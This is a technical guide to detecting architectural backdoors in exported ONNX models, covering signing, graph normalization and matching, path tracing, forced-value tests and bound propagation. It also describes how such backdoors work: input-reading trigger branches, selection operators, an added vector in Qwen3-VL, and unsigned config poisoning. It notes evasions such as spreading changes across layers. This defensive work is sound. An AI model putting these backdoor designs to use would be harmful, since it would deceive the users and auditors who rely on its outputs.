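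A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the graph is free of backdoors. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates three claims that a signer can make. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim identifies the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim describes something about the model itself, such as its benchmark score. A signature shows who made the claim and makes later changes to it detectable, but the claim can still be false.

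The time of signing matters too, because a signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. CoSAI points out that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, after training, optimization and packaging, so a customer who verifies the signature still has to trust NVIDIA for those earlier steps.

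A signature on a quantized file doesn't connect it to the original weights either. Liu and Tsai observe that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. They recommend that whoever converts the model sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, so that others can repeat it and compare the result. Repeating the conversion can't expose a backdoor in the original weights, because an honest conversion of malicious weights also reproduces exactly.

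Signing only some of the files in a release leaves the others open to change. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses a model's templates and configuration files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing and checking the whole release would have prevented the attack.

Verification is less common than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. On Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, an add-on from the Sigstore project can automate the check by verifying the model before the program that uses it starts. CoSAI recommends checking right after download and, ideally, again just before the model loads into memory.

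The security assurance case from ONNX (2026) covers matters such as memory-safe parsing and the integrity of the project's own Python packages. A valid signature on a package shows that the user has the genuine ONNX library, but it doesn't verify the models they open with it. ONNX's checker can't rule out a backdoor either, because a fully valid graph can contain one. The checker also doesn't run automatically when a model is loaded, and it may accept a model that breaks the specification.

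### A signed graph for training

The idea of signing a graph that an expert has checked predates architectural backdoors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) proposed it as a defense against an attacker who tampers with the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The malicious code creates triggered examples during training and adds their error to the loss, so the model learns the backdoor even from clean data. Computing each added error takes another pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph that the training software uses to update the weights.

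Under the proposal, an expert builds and checks the correct training graph, then signs it and publishes it with the model's code. The training software compares its graph with the signed one at every step, because the attack can work even if it runs in only some of the steps. The graphs must match exactly. Counting the loss functions isn't enough, because the malicious code can compute a loss without calling one.

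The proposal assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the signed graph. It would fail if the loss code could update the model without changing the graph, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate. The check also has to happen during training because the exported file doesn't include the loss code. The file's graph looks normal, and the backdoor is only in the weights.

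## Comparing the exported graph with the reference

A graph comparison pairs each operator in the candidate with its counterpart in the reference and lists any operators left unmatched. Two untampered exports of the same model can differ in their names, their order and even their number of operators, so comparing the files line by line doesn't work. The auditor first normalizes both graphs, which means putting them into a common form, and then matches them.

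### Putting both graphs into a common form

Normalization changes the files, so the auditor should work on copies and apply every step to both graphs.

1. Validate both files with ONNX's checker, including its optional shape inference, which works out the size of each intermediate value. List any custom operators as well. The matching step treats two custom operators with the same name and settings as equal, even if different code runs behind them.
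2. Put both graphs on the same operator-set version. Each ONNX file declares a version, and an operator can change between versions. Squeeze, which removes dimensions of size 1, takes its list of dimensions as an attribute up to version 12 and as an input from version 13. Comparing exports from either side of that change would show a missing attribute and a new constant at every Squeeze. The safest remedy is to export the reference again at the candidate's version.
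3. Give both graphs the same input shapes. An exporter can leave a dimension open, such as the number of images in a batch, and it then often adds operators that measure the input and calculate later shapes from it. With fixed shapes, these calculations become constants.
4. Inline functions and, where possible, nested graphs. A function is a group of operators that the file defines once and calls by name, and inlining replaces each call with the operators themselves. The nested graphs of an If or Loop operator usually have to stay where they are, so the auditor compares them as separate graphs. ONNX lets a nested graph read values from the surrounding graph without listing them, and the auditor should add those values to its inputs.
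5. Fold constants, which means calculating in advance the result of any operator whose inputs are all fixed numbers. One exporter may store a weight array already transposed, while another stores the original and adds a Transpose operator. After folding, both graphs hold the transposed array.
6. Replace arbitrary names with standard ones, but keep the names of the model's inputs and outputs, which the surrounding program uses.

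Names are a poor basis for matching because they are optional. In *Comparing Networks Layer by layer*, developers of the deep-learning framework Eclipse Aidge discuss a script that broke because it looked up operators by name.

Fixing the shapes and folding constants can delete operators, including a branch that depends only on the size of the input. The auditor should list the operators deleted from each graph and compare the two lists. A trigger detector that reads the content of the input will survive, because its result isn't fixed in advance. When Ring and Divyanshu converted their altered camera model to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference, the backdoor still worked.

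Comparing the graphs before normalizing them can also help. *Diff your ONNXs*, the PyPI page for a comparison tool, advises against running a popular simplifier first because it may rename or remove operators, so that they no longer match between the two models. An auditor can compare both the raw and the normalized graphs, and keep a table linking each normalized operator to the original ones so that findings can name operators in the delivered file.

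### Matching the operators

Matching two graphs can be very slow. If a graph had 13 operators that all looked alike, a program might have to consider 13! pairings, or about 6.2 billion. An auditor's problem is closer to finding one graph inside a larger one, since an altered candidate has extra operators. That problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect every method to be impractically slow on some large graphs.

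Model graphs are usually easy to match because their operators are easy to tell apart. The unaltered camera model has three convolutions, four Relu operators (which replace negative numbers with zero), three pooling operators, one reshape and two fully connected layers. Pairing only operators of the same type reduces the possible pairings from 6.2 billion to 3! × 4! × 3! × 1! × 2! = 1,728. Separately trained weight arrays are almost never identical, so the convolutions and fully connected layers can be matched by their weights. This leaves 4! × 3! = 144 pairings. The connections determine which of these is correct, because only one Relu takes the first convolution's output as its input, and so on down the graph.

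A matching program can follow the same reasoning:

```
match(R, C):                  # R = reference, C = candidate
    pair the inputs of R with the inputs of C, and likewise the outputs

    for each weight array that R and C both contain:
        if one operator in R and one in C read it,
           and they have the same type and attributes:
            pair them

    for rule in (strict, relaxed):
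        repeat until no new pair appears:
            for each pair (r, c) and each connection of r and c:
                look at the unpaired neighbors of r and c there
                if exactly one neighbor of r and one of c agree
                   under the rule:
                    pair them

    report every operator without a partner
    for each pair (r, c):
        report attributes and constants that differ
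        report each input of c whose source is not the partner
            of the source of the same input of r
```

The strict rule matches two operators only if they have the same type, attributes and constants, while the relaxed rule requires only the same type. The relaxed rule lets the program report an edited convolution as a changed convolution, which is more useful than reporting one missing operator and one new one. Addition and multiplication give the same result when their inputs are swapped, so the program should put those inputs in a standard order.

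If the program pairs operators wrongly, it can raise a false alarm, but it can't pass an altered graph. The candidate passes only if every operator has a match with the same type, attributes and constants, and every connection, including those to the model's outputs, also has a match. A graph that passes is therefore the same as the reference except for names and order, however the program chose the pairs.

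When the weights differ, for example because someone has quantized or retrained the candidate, the program can compare the shapes of the arrays instead. Every weight array in the camera model has a different shape, so this works as well as comparing the numbers. A language model may have dozens of layers with identical shapes, so the program has to work inward from the inputs and outputs to tell them apart.

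### What to report

A single similarity score can't tell an auditor where to look. The following quantities can:

- Unmatched operators are those without a partner. The auditor should list them separately for the candidate and the reference, because an addition and a removal mean different things.
- New consumers of a graph input are operators that read the input directly in the candidate, but have no partner that reads it in the reference.
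- A new producer of a graph output is an operator that writes the output in the candidate but isn't the partner of the operator that writes it in the reference. Each output has either the expected producer or a new one.
- New constants are stored arrays in the candidate with no equal in the reference, wherever the file keeps them. The auditor should give the size of each one and the operators that read it.
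- Changed attributes are settings that differ between paired operators.
- Changed weights are stored numbers that differ between paired operators. The auditor should give both how many differ and the largest difference.
- Rewired inputs are connections between paired operators that have moved. Someone can alter a model this way without adding a single operator.

Before version 4 of the ONNX file format, a file had to list every weight as a graph input too, so an auditor counting the inputs has to separate the weights from the inputs that users supply.

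### The camera model, compared

Ring and Divyanshu publish the definition of their unaltered model, which is enough to work out that a clean export should contain 13 operators. Three convolutions, each followed by a Relu and a pooling operator, account for nine. The other four are a reshape, which turns the result into a single row of numbers for each image, followed by a fully connected layer, a Relu and a second fully connected layer, which produces the two scores. The definition also includes dropout, which randomly blanks values during training, but dropout does nothing at inference and exporters normally omit it.

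The images are 64 pixels on each side. Pooling halves this three times, to 8, so the first fully connected layer receives 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192 numbers. The rest follows from the layer sizes:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 × 32 × 3 × 3 = 864 | 32 | 896 |
| Second convolution | 32 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 18,432 | 64 | 18,496 |
| Third convolution | 64 × 128 × 3 × 3 = 73,728 | 128 | 73,856 |
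| First fully connected | 8,192 × 256 = 2,097,152 | 256 | 2,097,408 |
| Second fully connected | 256 × 2 = 512 | 2 | 514 |
| All | 2,190,688 | 482 | 2,191,170 |

Five layers, each with one weight array and one bias array, have ten weight tensors in total. The operator count is less certain than the parameter count. For example, an exporter that writes each fully connected layer as a multiplication followed by an addition would produce 15 operators.

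Matching the two graphs starts with the five layers that have weights and spreads to their neighbors until all 13 original operators have a match. The altered graph also has three new branches from the input, one for each color channel. Their results combine into a single signal, which a selection operator uses to choose between the model's own scores and a fixed replacement.

| Quantity | Clean graph | Altered graph |
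|---|---|---|
| Original operators with a partner | 13 | 13 |
| Unmatched operators | None | Three branches, the operators that combine them, and the selection |
| Operators that read the image | 1 | 4 |
| Producer of the output | Second fully connected layer | Selection operator |
| New constants | None | Values for the detector and the replacement scores |
| Trained weight tensors | 10 | 10 |
| Trained parameters | 2,191,170 | 2,191,170 |

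The exact number of unmatched operators depends on the exporter, because one line of PyTorch can become several ONNX operators. The input and output rows vary less, and a difference in either would be reason enough to inspect the new branches and decide whether they are harmful.

Comparing the trained weights would reveal no difference. The altered definition declares the same five layers with the same names and sizes, so the original weights load into it unchanged. The identical clean accuracy suggests that Ring and Divyanshu loaded them, in which case all 2,191,170 numbers would match. Comparing every stored array might still expose the new constants if the exporter saved them alongside the weights.

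### Differences with innocent causes

The camera model is an easy case because the two exports differ only in the backdoor. Childress and colleagues warn that inspecting a graph often misses obfuscated or deeply interleaved logic, and that comparing graphs frequently fails against backdoors spread over many layers. Spreading the operators out doesn't help an attacker much when the reference is close, because each one still has no match in the reference. The warning matters more when export and optimization have left hundreds of other operators unmatched, and a person has to sort through them all. One of their examples instead hides a second model in a network's weights, where no graph comparison would find it.

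The remedy is to repeat the legitimate changes on the reference until they cancel out:

| Cause | What the comparison shows | How to reproduce it on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | One operator in place of two or more, sometimes with new weights | Run the same optimizer with the same settings |
| Layout change | Extra Transpose operators and reordered weights | Convert for the same target and data layout |
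| Quantization | Operators that convert between number formats, integer weights and new scaling constants | Quantize with the same tool, settings and calibration data |
| Exporter version | Different operators for the same layer | Export with the candidate's exporter version |

The documentation for onnx_diagnostic, a Python tool that aligns two ONNX models, illustrates fusion by comparing a small image model before and after optimization. The ten inputs and weight arrays at the start match exactly. The tool then pairs a convolution with a "FusedConv" and leaves the Relu after it unpaired, because the fused operator performs both operations. Everything after that matches again. An auditor who ran the same optimization on the reference would see no differences.

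When an exporter or optimizer folds batch normalization into the convolution before it, the auditor can check the new weights with a little algebra. Batch normalization shifts and rescales the convolution's output. For a single number, the convolution computes z = wx + b, and the normalization computes y = s(z − m) + t, where s, m and t are fixed after training. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

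y = (sw)x + s(b − m) + t

so one convolution with weight sw and bias s(b − m) + t can replace both operators. Let w = 2, b = 1, s = 1.5, m = 1 and t = 0.5. The fused weight is 3 and the fused bias is 0.5. An input of 2 gives 6.5 either way. If the candidate contained a fused weight of 3.2, fusion wouldn't explain it.

Frameworks can store an image's height, width and color channels in different orders, called layouts. ONNX's convolution expects the channels first, and TensorFlow models often put them last, so a converter may add Transpose operators before and after a layer. These operators only reorder numbers. A legitimate Transpose appears where the data has to change from one layout to the other, and the auditor can check that the reordered weights contain the same values as the reference.

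An auditor who can't reproduce a quantized model exactly can still check how much each weight changed. Simple quantization divides each weight by a scale, rounds to a whole number and multiplies by the scale at inference. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 4 and returns as 0.4. The error can't exceed half the scale, here 0.05, unless the original value was outside the range the format can hold. A larger change needs another explanation. Some quantizers, for example, deliberately move weights further to make up for errors elsewhere.

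ONNX's developers say on GitHub that checking whether two builds of their software are identical requires using the same source revision, dependency versions, toolchain, target platform and build configuration. Re-exporting a reference requires matching much the same things. The target alone can make a large difference. A tutorial from the chip designer Arm builds two deployment files from the same copy of GPT-2, an early language model. One uses general-purpose code throughout, and the other uses a faster library for parts of the model, which can break the graph into fragments.

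If several changes overlap, the auditor should apply them to the reference one at a time and record which unmatched operators each one accounts for. Even if an operator looks like the product of an optimizer, the auditor should treat it as benign only if the optimizer produces it in the same place from a trusted reference.

### When the optimizer makes mistakes

The ONNX Optimizer is the obvious tool for reproducing fusion, but its faults can affect the comparison. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) ran it on 130 models from ONNX's public collection and compared the models' outputs before and after optimization. Schulz and colleagues incorrectly report the number of models as more than 500. An earlier version of the *DiTOX* paper calls the testing tool OODTE.

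With the optimizer's default settings, 12 cases, or 9.2% of the total, ended in a crash or an invalid model. Of the 93 classifiers, 28 (30.1%) gave different results, but their first choice never changed. The differences were in the top five or ten labels, and for most models they affected a small fraction of a percent of the images. The largest differences were in a version of ResNet50, where they affected 2% of images for the top five labels and 13% for the top ten.

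Of the 30 models that locate objects or label regions of an image, five gave different outputs. The optimized YOLOv3 found essentially the same objects, but its boxes overlapped the original boxes by only 84.81% on average. The outputs of one of the seven text models changed by a negligible amount.

Louloudakis and Rajan traced the label changes to two causes by running the optimizer's 47 transformations separately. In 11 of the 13 kinds of model affected, the optimizer had silently upgraded the file from format version 3 to version 4. In the other two, the transformation that should merge batch normalization into a convolution instead wrote out the normalization formula as several separate operators.

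That second bug could easily mislead an auditor because it leaves a run of plain arithmetic operators and stored constants that aren't part of the architecture, as some trigger detectors do. Running the same optimizer version on the reference should produce the same run of operators, so it would no longer show up as a difference. Two other transformations left unused weight arrays in a model, which would show up as new constants that no operator reads.

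Other tools in the chain have similar problems. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 previously unknown bugs after two weeks of automated testing, 40 in the TVM compiler and 16 in ONNX Runtime, which many products use to run ONNX files. Developers had confirmed 42 of them. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports that conversion changed the behavior of 6% of the tested models. An auditor should therefore run each graph before and after normalization and check that its outputs agree. If they don't, normalization has changed the model's behavior, and the comparison no longer describes the model that will be deployed.

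### What viewers and comparison tools hide

Netron, a widely used open-source viewer, draws one model at a time. It is good for following a path by hand, but the user has to compare two models by eye. By default the drawing omits most attributes, so it can look the same after an attribute changes. Selecting an operator shows its attributes in a side panel.

Google's Model Explorer handles large graphs better and can show two models side by side. It groups operators into layers that the user opens one at a time (Li and Jin, *Model Explorer*, 2024). The paper's example, a language model with almost 2,000 operators, would be nearly impossible to follow without the groups. But a closed group also hides any extra operator inside it, and the groups are based on names and other labels recorded by the training framework. An auditor should open every group that contains an unmatched operator, whatever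 the group's label.

The side-by-side view doesn't match operators between the two graphs. Google's *Model Explorer* page lists a feature that lets users load their own data for each operator and display it on the graph. An auditor could use this to load the results of a matching program, so that unmatched operators stand out.

Model Explorer needs a plug-in to open ONNX files, and the plug-in changes how the graph is displayed. According to PyPI's *Model Explorer ONNX Adapter*, it draws inputs, outputs and weights as nodes, although ONNX treats them as values. It also flattens the nested graphs of an If operator into the main graph and adds a "Phi" node where the two branches meet. For loops, it adds a "Capture" node to show which outside values the nested graph reads. This makes hidden connections easier to see, and searching for "Phi" should find the conditionals. However, an operator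 count taken from the display won't match the file.

A small backdoor barely changes the scores that some comparison tools calculate. *Diff your ONNXs* describes a tool that combines several measures of graph similarity into scores from 0 to 1 and lists the matches. PyPI's *onnxdiff* describes another, which runs ONNX's checker and then counts matching parts, such as 47 of 47 weight arrays. Even with the 19 operators that the within-batch attacks add, at least 99.5% of the altered model's operators could still match. An auditor therefore needs the full list of differences whenever the match isn't exact.

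onnx-array-api's *Tools* describes a function that prints a model as text, because plots of large graphs are slow and hard to read. onnx-array-api's *onnx tools* documents another function that shows the differences between two of these listings. Text comparison depends on line order, so two independent operators that have swapped places can look like a change.

onnx_diagnostic also works on a sequence, but it finds the cheapest way to turn one model's list of elements into the other's. This keeps the rest of the list aligned after an insertion. It assumes that both files represent the same model with different export or optimization settings, which is what an auditor is trying to establish. Its printed table gives each operator's type, output shape and name, but not where its inputs come from, so a rewired connection may not be visible there. A short script can fill that gap by listing the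 operators that read each input and the one that writes each output, since an ONNX file records both by name.

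## Inspecting extra branches and merge points

If the auditor has a reference, they start from the operators that the comparison left unmatched. Otherwise, they have to check every merge point in the graph. ResNet18 has only eight ordinary additions, so this can be done by hand, but a language model with thousands of operators needs a script. With or without a reference, the auditor must find out what data a branch reads, where it rejoins the model, and whether it could change the output on other inputs even though it does nothing on clean ones.

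### Tracing the paths

The auditor traces forward from every graph input, marking each operator the data reaches, then backward from every output, marking each operator that contributes to it. The same program can do both traces if it reverses the edges for the second, as RANUM does in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023), though RANUM looks for numerical faults rather than backdoors. Operators with both marks can carry information from input to output. An operator with only the backward mark works only on constants, and one with only the forward mark can't affect any output, provided the trace included the cache outputs.

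Next, the auditor lists the paths that bypass the learned layers. To find them, the auditor copies the graph, removes every operator that reads trained weights, and repeats the forward trace. In the clean camera model, the trace stops immediately because only the first convolution reads the image. In the altered model, the trace still runs from the image to the output through the three color branches and the selection operator.

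Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose rejecting every architecture with a direct connection from input to output. Taken strictly, this rule would not reject their own altered AlexNet, because its extra edge rejoins the model before the fully connected layers and so still reaches the output through learned layers. They acknowledge loosening the requirement for a direct path, which works as long as the trigger rarely appears by accident during training.

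A better test looks at each merge point for an operand that has bypassed the learned layers while another has gone through them:

| Merge point | Main operand | Other operand |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in ResNet18's first block | Image, after three convolutions | Image, after one convolution |
| Addition in the altered AlexNet | Image, after five convolutions | Image, after no learned layer |
| Selection in the altered camera model | Image, after five learned layers | Stored scores, with a condition computed from the image by no learned layer |
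| Attention mask in a language model | Attention scores, after learned layers | Positions and padding, after no learned layer |

This test flags both backdoors and passes the ResNet18 addition, but it also flags the attention mask. Other legitimate models would fail it too, such as image-restoration networks that predict the noise in a picture and subtract it from the original, and object detectors that use the original picture's size to scale their boxes. A direct path is therefore a reason to inspect a model, but rejecting every model that has one would be too strict for general use.

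The test can also miss a backdoor because an exported file doesn't record which arrays came from training. A branch that contains its own convolution may therefore appear to pass through a learned layer. If there is a reference, the auditor can treat as learned only the layers whose weights match it. The test can miss detectors that don't read the input, too. In one altered GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Langford and colleagues' user study, the detector reads only the network's own output.

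For each operand at a merge point, the auditor should record the operator that produces it, the graph inputs that reach it, the learned layers between those inputs and the operand, and any stored constants. The auditor should record the same details for the conditions and indices that select data, and for convolution weights, which are normally fixed but can be computed from the input. Langford and colleagues advise banning hypernetworks, networks that output the weights of other networks, because they make a backdoor extremely hard to locate.

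The auditor should also check whether the layers near the output treat every class the same way. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a version of their backdoor that forces a chosen class by changing only that class's score. It succeeded every time, even after the model was retrained from scratch, but they considered the unusual output layer much easier to spot by eye.

### Logging operands and forcing values

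Tracing the graph shows which operands could affect the output, but the auditor has to run the model to see which ones do so on clean inputs. ONNX lets the auditor declare an intermediate value as an extra graph output, so a copy of the model can output the value of every operand during a run. The auditor should turn off the runtime's optimizations so that the operators that run match those in the file.

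The log needs to record the lowest and highest value of each element across all the inputs. A single range for the whole array can mislead, because an operand that is always (0, 5) has a range of 0 to 5 but never changes. The number of inputs also matters. An operand that varies on one clean input in 1,000 would still appear constant in about 5% of runs of 3,000 inputs.

An operand that depends on the input but never varies may belong to a dormant branch. To test it, the auditor makes another copy of the model and replaces the operand with a different value that the preceding operators could produce. For example, a true-or-false condition has two possible values, and the output of a Relu can't be negative.

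Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the scores (1.2, 3.4, 0.5), so it predicts the second class. One version of the model adds the output of an extra branch to these scores. That output is (0, 0, 0) on every clean input, but the branch's last operator allows values from 0 to 6.

In another version, a concatenation puts the scores in row 0 and a second set, (1.2, 3.4, 9), in row 1. An index that is 0 on every clean input then selects the row.

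| Merge point | Forced value | Output | Winning class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | (1.2, 3.4, 0.5) | Second |
| Addition | Branch set to (1, 0, 0) | (2.2, 3.4, 0.5) | Second |
| Addition | Branch set to (6, 0, 0) | (7.2, 3.4, 0.5) | First |
| Concatenation and selection | None | (1.2, 3.4, 0.5) | Second |
| Concatenation and selection | Row 1 set to (0, 0, 0) | (1.2, 3.4, 0.5) | Second |
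| Concatenation and selection | Index set to 1 | (1.2, 3.4, 9) | Third |

When a branch merges by addition, forcing a small value on it changes the scores but not the winning class, so the auditor should compare raw outputs and try both ends of the permitted range.

With the concatenation, the suspicious operand is the index, which selects the row. Row 1 looks active in the log because two of its three numbers are copies of the model's own scores and vary from image to image. Changing row 1 has no effect while the index selects row 0, so an auditor who tested only the inputs to the concatenation would conclude that nothing was wrong.

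Forcing a value into an ordinary skip connection also changes the output, so a changed output doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. An operand is suspicious if it depends on the input, stays the same across clean inputs, and changes the output when the auditor forces it to a different value. Even then, the auditor hasn't shown that any real input would produce that value.

An unchanged output doesn't rule out a backdoor in the branch. On an interleaved path, several signals may have to be active at once, so the auditor may need to force operands in pairs. Forty constant operands make 780 pairs, which a script can test on a small model. If the branch writes to a key-value cache, the effect may appear only on the next run.

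### Innocent reasons for a constant operand

Biases and other stored numbers never vary, but no graph input reaches them, so the trace has already excluded them. Other constant operands need a closer look:

| Cause | Why the operand stays constant | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image size | The graph calculates shapes from the input, and every test image has the same shape | Use another size, if the model accepts one |
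| No padding | All the test prompts have the same length, so the padding mask has nothing to hide | Run prompts of different lengths in one batch |
| Numerical guard | The model replaces very small divisors with a minimum, and no divisor gets that small | Confirm that the result is used only as a divisor |
| Dead unit | Training left a neuron whose Relu gives zero on every ordinary input | Look for trained weights and neighbors with the same structure |
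| Narrow test set | No test picture has overlapping boxes, so the step that removes duplicates does nothing | Add more varied clean inputs |

If a reference model is available, the auditor can log the same operands in it. A unit that is dead in the original model should also be dead in the candidate, whereas an added branch has no counterpart to log. Without a reference, the best evidence for an innocent explanation is a clean input that makes the operand vary as expected.

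### Calculating bounds instead of sampling

Interval bound propagation covers a whole range of inputs at once, while a log covers only the inputs the auditor ran. It replaces each input number with an interval, then calculates an interval for each operator's result. The method is sound, meaning that the final interval contains every output the network can give for inputs in the chosen range, as *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) explains.

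Let a and b be two pixel values between 0 and 1, and let a layer compute 3a − 2b + 1. The lowest result is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 and the highest is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, so the interval is [−1, 4]. A Relu then gives [0, 4]. If the pixel values could reach 2, the same calculation would give [−3, 7] before the Relu and [0, 7] after it.

If a branch ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, its output stays in that range however far the auditor widens the range of pixel values or changes the weights before it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest searching for this property because a trigger detector normally gives a signal between two fixed values. They report no experiment with the search, and it would produce many false alarms, since sigmoids are common in ordinary models and some image networks multiply each channel by a learned value between 0 and 1. The auditor can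 shorten the list by keeping only the bounded outputs that reach a merge point without passing through a learned layer.

Interval bounds are more useful for ruling a branch out. If a branch computes Relu(a − 1) and a is between 0 and 1, then a − 1 is in [−1, 0] and the Relu always gives zero, so no permitted pixel can activate the branch. But if the surrounding program lets through a pixel with the value 2, the branch can output 1.

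The input range therefore has to cover everything the deployed program will accept. In a related case, Bober-Irizar and colleagues used automated architecture search to look for backdoors, and the only ones that survived retraining responded to values outside the normal data, such as negative pixels.

Interval arithmetic often gives ranges too wide to be conclusive. For example, if a is in [0, 1], then a − a is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of a as independent and gives [−1, 1]. RANUM partly addresses this by splitting arrays into blocks and keeping a separate interval for each.

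*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a tool that reads ONNX files and computes either interval bounds or tighter bounds using a method called CROWN. CROWN works backward from the output to build a linear formula in terms of the input. Where two paths lead back to the same value, it adds their coefficients. For a − a, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so they cancel and the bound is exactly zero. Nonlinear operators still need approximations, and Luna's guarantees don't account for floating-point rounding errors.

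Luna supports only about a dozen operations, including convolution, addition, Relu and sigmoid. LeCates and Wu don't list multiplication, concatenation, pooling, comparison or element-wise selection among them, so Luna couldn't analyze the altered camera model. An auditor can still calculate interval bounds for a short branch by hand or with a small script, because the rule for each operation is simple.

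### Why the middle of the model needs inspection too

Langford and colleagues' shortcut is to check only the parts of the model that handle interpretable data. This fails for an exported file, because anyone who edits the file has the finished weights and can place a detector on an internal value. Schulz and colleagues point out that standard ONNX libraries make such edits easy, and that ONNX Runtime's documentation describes no built-in check of the graph's integrity.

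The shortcut of tracing only interpretable data would find the detector in the backdoors that Briglia and colleagues built for image-and-text models, because that detector reads token numbers. Token numbers normally go to the embedding table and perhaps to a mask, but in the altered Qwen3-VL an operator at layer 24 also reads them. The stored vector that the backdoor adds at that layer comes from the model's own internal values, so an auditor using the shortcut would have no reason to inspect the addition. If the detector also read internal values, the auditor would miss the whole backdoor. The operand log and the forced-value test should therefore cover every merge point.

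Briglia and colleagues also tested a way to monitor internal values while the model runs. For each input, they measured how much the model's internal state changes direction from one layer to the next. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the state is (4, 0) and a backdoor adds (0, 3), for example, the similarity between the old and new states is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8. They trained an anomaly detector on clean inputs only, then ran it on both clean and triggered ones:

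| Model | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, for finding images that match a text | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL, for answering questions about images | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

For Qwen3-VL, the trigger ranked first among the words suspected of causing the alarm in 499 of the 500 cases. Deleting the top-ranked word removed the alarm in 491 of the 500.

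These results are good for a method that needs no examples of the backdoor, but the false alarms would be a burden. At a false alarm rate of 2.6%, a service with 10,000 clean requests a day would get 260 false alarms. The method also depends on somebody supplying the trigger, so it can't clear a model before deployment. Briglia and colleagues tested it only against their own backdoors, which make one large change at one layer, and they warn that an attacker could spread smaller changes over several layers.

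### Why banning operators fails

A hub or company can't blocklist every combination of operations that could detect a backdoor's trigger, and banning the operations themselves would also block ordinary models. Langford and colleagues searched for ways to build a single logic gate from common machine-learning operations. Using four operations, they found 1,067 exact versions and 7,709 slightly imprecise ones, and the number grew exponentially as they allowed more operations.

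One proposed rule bans runs of operators that have no learned weights, with exceptions for known activation functions such as Mish. The rule targets the structure of a trigger detector, so it doesn't depend on which operations an attacker picks. But it would reject many legitimate exports, including those where an optimizer has written out a normalization formula as separate operators. It works better as a way to choose which branches to trace and test first. Alerts from commercial scanners can be used the same way.

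### How well people find backdoors by reading

Langford and colleagues tested whether people could find architectural backdoors in Python model definitions. Their 11 participants came from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues call them professional reviewers, which makes the result sound more damning than it is.

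In the first part, participants who didn't know about the backdoors spent a minute on each of two definitions and said which they preferred. They chose the backdoored one in 12 of 36 comparisons (33%). Their reasons were mostly simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

In the second part, they knew that a backdoor might be present and had two minutes to find anything suspicious in a definition. The paper reports this part inconsistently. Adding up the rows of its results table gives different totals from the ones it prints:

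| Result | Sum of the rows | Printed total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of backdoored definitions | 30 | 30 |
| Backdoor identified | 11 (36.7%) | 10, given as 36.66% |
| Innocent part suspected in a backdoored definition | 17 (56.7%) | 19 (63.33%) |
| Reviews of clean definitions | 25 | 25 |
| Innocent part suspected in a clean definition | 10 (40%) | 10 (40%) |

The paper's headline figure of 37% matches 11 of 30. According to the text, participants identified backdoors in 10 of 55 cases, which would be 18%, but 25 of those cases had no backdoor to find. The text also gives a misidentification rate of 74%, which matches the printed totals of 29 wrong suspicions out of 39. The rows add up to 27 out of 38, or 71%.

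Detection rates also varied widely between models. Participants found the backdoor in eight of 11 reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, but in only three of 19 reviews of the other four. The GoogLeNet backdoor that reads only the output was found in just one in eight reviews. Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. Their most common false alarm was ordinary code that downloads pretrained weights from a link.

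The later study by Briglia and colleagues allowed more time for the first look, giving 14 practitioners 15 minutes with the files before warning them about backdoors. Participants preferred the backdoored version in 18 of 28 choices. After the warning, one of the 14 found one of the two backdoors. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of each file.

Both papers say their samples are too small for statistical conclusions. Both studies also tested people reading source code, where style and familiar names influence judgment. An exported graph removes most of those distractions but is harder to read, and neither study shows which effect is larger.

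### AI reviewers

Langford and colleagues gave the same six backdoored definitions to two free chatbots on January 21, 2024. GPT-3.5 found essentially nothing. Google's Bard identified about half of the backdoors with the simpler prompts but did worse with a more detailed one, which it twice refused to answer. It also wrongly flagged harmless parts, including five in an unaltered ResNet. The paper's claim that language models outperform humans is based on Bard's results, and both chatbots are now obsolete.

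More recent evidence comes from compiled programs, which, like exported models, are reviewed without source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network programs and gave AI agents standard tools for analyzing machine code, including Ghidra. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time.

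In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function that contained a backdoor and identified that it ran a system command, but classified this as a normal feature of the program without checking where the command came from. It came from a network message that an attacker could send. Someone auditing a model's graph makes the same mistake if they recognize a selection operator as an attention mask without tracing where its condition comes from.

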